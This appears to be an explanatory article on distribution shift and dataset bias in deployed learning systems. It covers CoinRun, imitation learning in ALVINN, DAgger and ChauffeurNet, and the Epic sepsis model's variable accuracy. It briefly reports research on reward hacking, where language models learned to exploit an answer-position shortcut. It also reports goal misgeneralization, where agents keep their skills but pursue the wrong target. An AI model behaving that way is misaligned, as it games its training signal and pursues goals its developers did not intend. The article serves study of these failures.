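# Distribution shift in deployed AI agents: dataset bias, uncertainty estimates and adversarial testing

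## What distribution shift and dataset bias are

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a machine-learning system learned its task and those it encounters in use. Dataset bias, a frequent cause, is a systematic mismatch between collected data and the situations they are meant to represent. Both affect any system that learns from examples, but they cause more problems for agents, which observe their surroundings and choose actions that affect what they observe next. A photo-labelling program's labels don't affect which photograph it receives next, but a driving program that drifts towards the kerb then sees the road from nearer the kerb. Small mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar views, where it makes more mistakes, a problem researchers call compounding error.

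An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many numbers that training adjusts until the actions produce good results. The training distribution describes which situations come up during training and how often, and the deployment distribution describes the same for situations in use. Games are a good way to see the whole problem on a small scale. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines both distributions for games, as probabilities over the levels an agent may face.

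CoinRun is a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built at OpenAI to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent's only input is a 64×64-pixel colour image. A generator can produce practically any number of different levels.

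### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward as the only feedback. Eight practised on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a fresh level every time, about two million in all. Every agent had the same amount of practice, 256 million time steps, and the team repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets. These are some of the averages for the stronger of the two network designs that went through the full test:

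| Levels in training | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the middle column would pick the worst agent as the best. The agent trained on 100 levels had overfitted. Its success came from features of those particular levels and did not carry over to others of the same kind. The weaker network needed still more variety, reaching 87.6% on unseen levels with 16,000 training levels. As the number of training levels grew, its success on them fell from 99.5% to 89.2%, presumably because it could no longer rely on memorising them.

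CoinRun is also an easy case. In a maze game from the same work, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only when agents trained on 128,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which extends the approach to a suite of games, reports heavy overfitting in most of them when agents train on 500 levels.

Strictly speaking, none of this is distribution shift, because the same generator produced the training levels and the unseen levels. The agents had trained on too few levels, a problem that more data of the same kind fixes.

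### What a test score covers

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, examples set aside at random before training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat the resulting score as a guarantee of average performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee does not hold outside that distribution, and a short argument in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows how completely it fails there.

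Suppose that a group of situations never occurs in training but makes up a fifth of the cases in use. Imagine two worlds that differ only in this group, where every correct yes-or-no answer in one world is reversed in the other. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learner has no basis for producing different predictors. On each case in the group, the predictor is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least 20%, and in one of them the error is at least 10%. A perfect score on held-out data doesn't rule out this error, because the held-out data contain no cases from the group either.

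This worst case is rare in practice, and many systems do work in new places. But the argument rules out any guarantee made without assumptions, so a claim that a model will work somewhere new needs an assumption about what stays the same. The usual names for kinds of shift refer to such assumptions.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the right answer for each input stays the same. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of an answer given the input, does not. For example, a tree-recognition app might be built from photographs taken in July and used in January. More of the photographs show bare twigs in January, but the right answer for a photograph of an oak twig is still "oak".

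In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but more people have it, so someone with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease. Suppose 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a certain cough. If 1% of the population is sick, a patient with the cough has the disease with probability 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. If the outbreak raises the sick share to 10%, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. A program trained before the outbreak would still report 7%.

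Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input, which means that P(Y | X) changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes it as a change in the definitions of the labels. For example, a reader might come to regard a weekly newsletter they once enjoyed as junk. The emails look the same, but the spam filter should now treat them differently.

These kinds of shift call for different corrections. If a clinic sees more coughing patients than last month because of an outbreak, its software should raise the probability of disease for every one of them. If the clinic has instead started to serve a neighbourhood where people cough more for other reasons, and a given patient's risk has not changed, the software should leave its probabilities alone. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone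 cannot show which has happened, so somebody has to bring in knowledge of causes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) do this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, where they choose label shift as the model for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that the categories can also overlap, because the assumptions behind covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input fully determines the answer.

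### Dataset bias and shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a simple network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by location.

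At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People choose shape because they already know what a star is, but nothing in the pictures makes it a better rule than the others.

Biased data give models misleading cues without anyone intending it. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They argue that larger datasets do not reliably help, because a bigger collection made in the same way repeats the same regularities.

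Zhao reduces the mechanism to two features: one that gives the right answer in every environment, and one that matches the right answer at a rate that depends on the environment. If that rate is high in every training environment, the second feature looks as reliable as the first, and the model will tend to rely on it if it is also easier to learn. Only environments in which the rate varies can show that the second feature is unreliable.

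Language models also learn shortcuts from biased datasets. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A. The models learned to pick that position, even though every training example was factually and logically correct.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun has this kind of dataset bias, which is hard to notice because it is part of the design. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every level the generator produces. An agent that scores 98% on unseen levels may have learned either.

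Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, far more than the 16,000 at which the gap in the table above had nearly closed, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. This is close to a pure covariate shift, because the right move in any given picture is still the one that leads to the coin. The agents avoided the obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

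A raw success rate can make this failure look milder than it is. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that cycled at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down got it in 55.50%. The trained agent evidently bumped into most of its coins on the way, and better survival alone could explain the remaining 3.63 percentage points. In one recorded level, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

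Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agents had learned to go to the wall instead of to go right. In all 114 runs in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies for the coin, one being movement to the right and the other the wall.

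Varying the right feature of the training data helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random spot in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, agents learned to find it anywhere in the level, including places where it had never appeared in training.

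2% is not a reliable rule of thumb, because Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller non-zero shares and other games need more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels in three small maze games. In one, about 1% was enough. In the other two, the agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached roughly 10%. They also prove why a small share can fail. If each level is worth a reward of at most 1, and one level in a hundred separates the coin from the right-hand end, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 of average reward. Training never finds the exact best policy, and if it can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at one that ignores the coin.

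Instead of random practice, the same team tried training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the maze game where the cheese usually sits in a corner, this worked when 1% of levels were revealing, while random practice needed about 10%. The method depends on a decent estimate of the best possible score. In the most complex of the three games, one version with a poor estimate did worse than random practice.

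Armstrong and colleagues instead had their agent use unrewarded play in the new levels to form two candidate goals, then let a person pick the right one. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. That is a real gain from a single human answer, but the algorithm is proprietary and they report results only on CoinRun.

### A lost skill and a wrong target

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail outside training. In a capability generalization failure, the agent loses its skill, as when it has trained on 100 levels and dies on the next one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skill but applies it to the wrong target, for example by clearing every obstacle and running past the coin. Both failures result in low reward, so an engineer cannot tell from the reward alone which one has occurred.

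Their formal test asks whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed mechanical reaction to whatever is in front of it. If goal pursuit is the better explanation but reward is low, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. They tried the test on paths they constructed in a small grid. The calculated probability of goal pursuit was 99.99% for a policy that headed to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large environments.

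The distinction affects both how to fix a failure and how much harm it can do. Training on more levels of the same kind raised one agent's score from 67% to 98%, but it would not help an agent that runs past the coin, because all of those levels reward running right. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong target can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

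It is hard to predict which wrong target an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects, where shape tended to influence their choices more than colour. Still, a simple ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted which of two it would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit. Targets from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target, so an agent's latest training may be a poor guide to its behaviour in unfamiliar places.

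### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. In the textbook model of an epidemic, for example, an infected person passes the disease to β others a day while nearly everybody is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days, so early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 a day both for β = 0.3 with D = 10 and for β = 0.7 with D = 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, while the second predicts less than 5%. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure started.

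Large neural networks can also score almost the same on a standard test yet differ widely when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On the standard test of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all of them scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which evaluate models under deliberately changed conditions. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard score was almost no use in predicting which models would do well on the stress tests. Thirty larger models, pre-trained on some 300 million images, did much better on average, but their standard deviation still rose from 0.1 points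 on the ordinary photographs to 1.9 on ones with altered contrast. The increase was smaller on some tests. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the first group's standard deviation was only about double that on the standard test.

In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents ran past the coin whatever the seed. The training levels don't determine the goal there either, but something in the networks or the training method favours "go right" so consistently that the seed hardly matters. Underspecification can therefore produce the same fault in every copy of a model or a different fault in each. The second case is harder to test for, because one copy passing a stress test is little evidence that the next will.

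### AUROC and calibration

Measuring such losses takes more than a success rate, especially for systems that raise alarms or report their confidence. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model gives two sick patients risk scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy patients 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in all three pairs involving the 0.9 score and in two of the three involving the 0.6 score, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

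Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 100 patients a 70% risk of being sick and 70 of them turn out to be sick, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 40 are sick, it overstates the risk by 30 percentage points.

A model can be good at ranking patients and bad at estimating their risk. Halving every score in the AUROC example halves the stated risks but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. The outbreak also leaves the AUROC unchanged, because sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. But the program reports a 7% risk when the true risk is 47%, an error that a hospital tracking only AUROC would miss.

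A model's AUROC and calibration can't be assumed to hold under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. AUROC varied more between models on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

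Adapting the model means training it further on data from the new setting, or giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones (importance weighting). Estimating its uncertainty means working out when its answers can be trusted, so that the system can stop or ask for help when they can't. One method, conformal prediction, gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Searching for its failures means deliberately changing the conditions, or training an opponent to exploit its weaknesses, before the failures occur in deployment.

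## A driving network that had only seen good driving

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van around Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s. Its builder, Dean Pomerleau, trained it on examples of a person driving. Researchers call this imitation learning, which means training a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) treats Pomerleau's project as the founding work of the field.

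The first version learned from computer-generated pictures instead of a driver. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes training it on 1,200 road scenes, each paired with the right steering direction, because real images of roads in every kind of light and weather would have been hard to collect. The van could then follow a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. But the scenes took about six hours of computing to generate and didn't always match the road. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on gentler bends than those of the test road had trouble at a sharp curve.

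### Fourteen extra views of the road

The later version learned from a person driving the van, as Pomerleau describes in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed it to a network with five hidden units, 30 output units and about 5,000 adjustable connections. The output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Training adjusted the connections to bring the output closer to the person's steering direction at that moment.

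A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings didn't show the view from a metre to the left or how to steer back from there. The network would need those examples once it was driving and strayed a little. Pomerleau had already pointed out in the first ALVINN paper that a network trained on real driving must also be trained on examples of recovering from mistakes.

The solution was to create the missing examples from the existing ones. Because the camera's position relative to the ground was known, software could shift and rotate each image to show how the road would look from elsewhere. It made 14 copies of each image, randomly shifted by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated by up to 6 degrees. For each copy, the software calculated the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for. If the driver was going straight ahead,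 a copy that placed the van too far left was paired with a turn to the right.

Long straight stretches caused another problem, because a network trained on nothing else for a while loses the ability to handle curves. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples and replaced an old one with each new one that had a similar steering direction, so examples of curves stayed in the store. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never seen. Pomerleau (1993) gives a later top speed of 55 miles per hour in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*.

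The shifted copies taught the network to recover, but they couldn't stop it from relying on features specific to the training drive. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. It had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on its left. The shifted copies couldn't correct this because they still showed the ditch on the right.

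### Why small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell worked out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) how badly a policy can do if it learns only from an expert's own runs. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the situations the expert meets, a task takes T steps, and each wrong step carries a penalty of at most 1. A program that labels T unrelated photographs with the same error rate makes e × T mistakes on average.

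Let e be an agent's average error rate per step in the situations the expert encountered, and T the number of steps in a run. Until its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations and e still applies. The chance of a mistake during the run is therefore at most e × T. After a mistake, the agent may be somewhere the expert never went, where e doesn't predict its behaviour. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes in total. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this total gives an expected number of mistakes of at most e × T².

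With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the photograph program makes 0.1 mistakes on average, while the agent's expected cost can reach 10, a hundred times as much. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so 100 steps would be four seconds of driving. Doubling the length of the task doubles the program's average number of mistakes and quadruples the agent's maximum expected cost.

The expected loss reaches the full 10 only if all the risk comes at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of going wrong on the first step and no risk afterwards, so the agent loses all 100 steps one time in ten. If the risk is the same at every step and the agent never recovers, it loses about 4.9 steps on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which each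 guess depends on the one before. The formula for that problem gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same e and T, so the number of mistakes can actually grow with T².

A held-out test doesn't reveal the problem, because recordings of the expert can only be used to measure error in situations the expert encountered. Bagnell describes a program that learned to steer a kart in a video game from a person's driving. Its error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data, but it still drove off the track, however much data it was trained on.

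### DAgger: labels for the agent's own mistakes

Recording the right action in every possible situation would solve the problem, but there are far too many situations. Ross and colleagues proposed recording it in the ones the agent gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program records every situation together with the expert's action.
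2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on these recordings.
3. The policy performs the task itself and makes its own mistakes.
4. For each situation that came up, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The program records this answer but doesn't carry it out.
5. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the learning algorithm trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a chosen number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

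The expert can also take over for a random share of the steps in the early rounds. This helps because the first policies are often so poor that they end up in places a better policy would never visit, where labels are mostly wasted.

The guarantee depends on how much harm a single wrong action can do. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy disagrees with the expert at rate e in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most u × T × e, which grows in proportion to T. For u = 3 and the earlier values of e and T, this bound is 0.3 instead of 10.

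So mistakes have to be recoverable for the bound to stay low. A driver who takes over a car half a metre off centre can steer it back within a few steps, so u is small. A collision can't be undone, and in the worst case u is as large as T, which brings the bound back to e × T².

The two bounds also use different error rates. In the first, e is measured on situations the expert encounters, while DAgger's error rate is measured on those the learner encounters, which are more varied and may be harder to learn. Under the guarantee, as Bagnell describes it, either the growing dataset becomes too hard for the learning algorithm to fit, or one of the policies trained along the way does well.

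### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The policy was a linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. A person supplied the labels, about 1,000 per lap. With plain imitation, the kart fell off three or four times a lap, by Bagnell's account, and more laps of expert driving didn't help because they all looked much alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from all rounds at random, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

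In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the policy that copied it had no examples of standing right up against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert labeled those situations and the policies learned to get out. The best policy averaged 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300 in a full stage. In its training, the expert took half of the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Without these expert steps, the average was 2,980, perhaps because the early data contained so many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

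The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Plain imitation got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same, so errors compound less and DAgger has less to correct.

Bagnell also reports a physical test in which a small aircraft learned from a pilot's corrections to fly through a dense forest nearly as well as the pilot. Many of the remaining failures had a different cause. The aircraft's policy had no memory, so it would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

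All of this takes expert time. Fifteen laps of the kart game required about 15,000 steering labels, or about 50 minutes of a person steering a kart that didn't respond. Twenty rounds of Mario took 100,000 labels, which is practical when the expert is a program but much less so when it is a person. The method also requires letting the unfinished policy act, which is harmless in a game but not on a public road.

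### ChauffeurNet: invented drifts and collisions

Waymo, the company that now runs robotaxis, returned to Pomerleau's approach on a far larger scale. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to 60 days at the wheel. Separate software turned the sensor data into an overhead map that showed other road users as boxes, and the network used this map to predict the car's path over the next two seconds. Even with this much data, a network trained only to imitate would get the car stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street or drive into it.

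Part of the trouble was that the network's inputs included the car's own recent path. In expert driving, a car that is slowing down for a stop sign usually keeps slowing down, so a network can learn the shortcut of continuing whatever the car was already doing and never start to brake by itself. Bansal and colleagues removed the past path from half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on other cues, such as the sign.

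The software then altered the recorded paths. It moved the car's position in the middle of a path by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth curve back to where the driver had ended up. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which the real drivers had never done. Training penalised the network whenever its predicted position overlapped another road user or the area beyond the road. In the final version, training also ignored the driver's path in a random half of the examples and used only the penalties and related goals.

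Bansal and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time and tested each version in simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario:

| Training | Parked car ahead | Car placed off centre before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | never recovered |
| With altered paths | hit it about half the time | recovered at lower speeds |
| With altered paths and penalties | hit it about half the time | recovered at lower speeds |
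| The same, with imitation at half weight | hit it about half the time | always recovered |
| The same, with imitation switched off in half of the examples | hit it 10% of the time | always recovered |

Training on the altered paths raised the recovery rate from zero to half of the cases, as the theory of compounding error would suggest. The altered paths alone didn't help the network pass the parked car, which required the penalties and the freedom to depart from the expert's example. The 10% is two runs out of 20, and in some variations the vehicle approached the parked car so fast that it had hardly any room to avoid it.

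The final version twice tried to pass a slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. The version with imitation at half weight did better when approaching the slow car at the highest speeds. The final version also handled turns and stop signs in a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

Recorded data can be a misleading test of a driving network. On 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving, the imitation-only network, which could not recover from a single drift, predicted the driver's path more accurately than the final network did.

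### When longer tasks cost nothing extra

Imitation from recordings alone, known as behavior cloning, remains the most common method, and it often works better than the T² bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains part of the reason. It studies training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. Most language models are trained with this loss too.

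Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set of M policies that includes the expert's. After n recorded runs, with probability 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n, where R is the highest total reward a run can earn. The length of the task doesn't appear in this bound. With a million policies, 1,000 recorded runs, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for completing the task, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether a run takes 100 steps or 10,000.

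This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and their bound depends on the number of recorded runs but not on their length. Suppose this bound is 10% for runs of 100 steps, with each step worth up to 1. The expected loss is then at most 10, as before. If the runs become twice as long and the error rate per step stays the same, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the loss rises to 40. But longer recordings also contain more expert actions to learn from, so the chance of a departure stays within 10% and the expected loss is at most 20.

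The result requires the policy to use the same learned parameters at every step, as practically all modern systems do. If the learner trains a separate policy for each step, the growth with T² can return, and DAgger's corrections help. Foster and colleagues prove that with shared parameters, no method of asking the expert for corrections can do better in general than learning from recordings, though it can on particular problems. They construct one where the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to recover from. DAgger needs only a few episodes on this problem, while learning from recordings can take arbitrarily many. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy. With rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed can then grow with T², even if corrections are available.

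The most doubtful assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Bagnell calls such assumptions far too strict in general. A linear function of a few hundred pixels surely can't reproduce how a person steers a kart, which may be why extra laps of expert driving didn't help in that game. When no available policy matches the expert, the remaining error can again grow with the length of the task, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

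Foster and colleagues made sure the assumption held in their experiments by using neural networks as experts and giving the learner the same design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the loss did not increase significantly with longer runs. It did increase with length in a language task, where a model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert, which had to become more complex to handle longer strings. In a car-racing game, where the expert's complexity grew much less, the loss rose only mildly.

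### When small errors grow exponentially

Steering angles and joint movements are continuous, so a policy almost never copies them exactly. A policy that is always a hundredth of a degree off differs from the expert at every step, which makes a guarantee based on the chance of any difference useless. A useful guarantee has to account for whether the small differences shrink or grow over time.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where the effect of any single disturbance fades exponentially fast. For example, an error that grew by 10% a step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from a smooth expert's data and produces a smooth policy without randomness.

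The result may not apply to a policy that responds abruptly to small changes, considers more than the current situation, or acts with a randomness that varies strongly from one situation to another. Simchowitz and colleagues use this to explain the success of two popular designs in robotics: policies that commit to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. The result also doesn't apply if the expert's recordings are spread out enough, and Pomerleau's shifted images spread them artificially.

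Not every task with continuous actions has this problem, either. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker controlled its joints with continuous forces, but its losses did not grow with the length of the walk.

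## A sepsis alarm that performs differently from hospital to hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. The program is part of Epic Systems' medical records software, which more than half of American hospitals use. Every 15 minutes, it uses the data in each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

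Independent tests at many hospitals show how much the model's performance varies from one to another. The model only predicts sepsis, but its alerts can change what doctors do, which changes the data it receives next, much as a steering network affects its next view of the road.

### Version 1 in new hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the total into a risk. Epic fitted it to data from three health care organizations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. A team at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, it raised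 an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined eleven sets of results for version 1, covering 922,754 patients, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. I², the share of variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was 99.7%. Samples this large can produce a high I² even when the differences are small, but here the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

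Nine of the eleven results come from one study of nine hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The pattern isn't consistent, since a hospital with 8.2% reached 0.70 and one with 6.5% only 0.60. Label shift alone can't explain the differences, because a change only in how common sepsis is would leave the AUROC unchanged. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

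Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Moving the threshold or rescaling the scores would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, though retraining the model on Michigan's data might have raised it.

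### Antibiotic orders as a clue

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can look accurate by repeating what the doctors think. Jenna Wiens, who led a later Michigan study, said more broadly that some of the health data the model relies on may unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan Engineering, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors*, 2024).

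That study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), covered 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The team took the highest score from each stay up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all signs that someone suspected sepsis.

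| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. So for most patients, the last row covers the period when a warning would have given clinicians new information, and the model did no better than guessing during that period.

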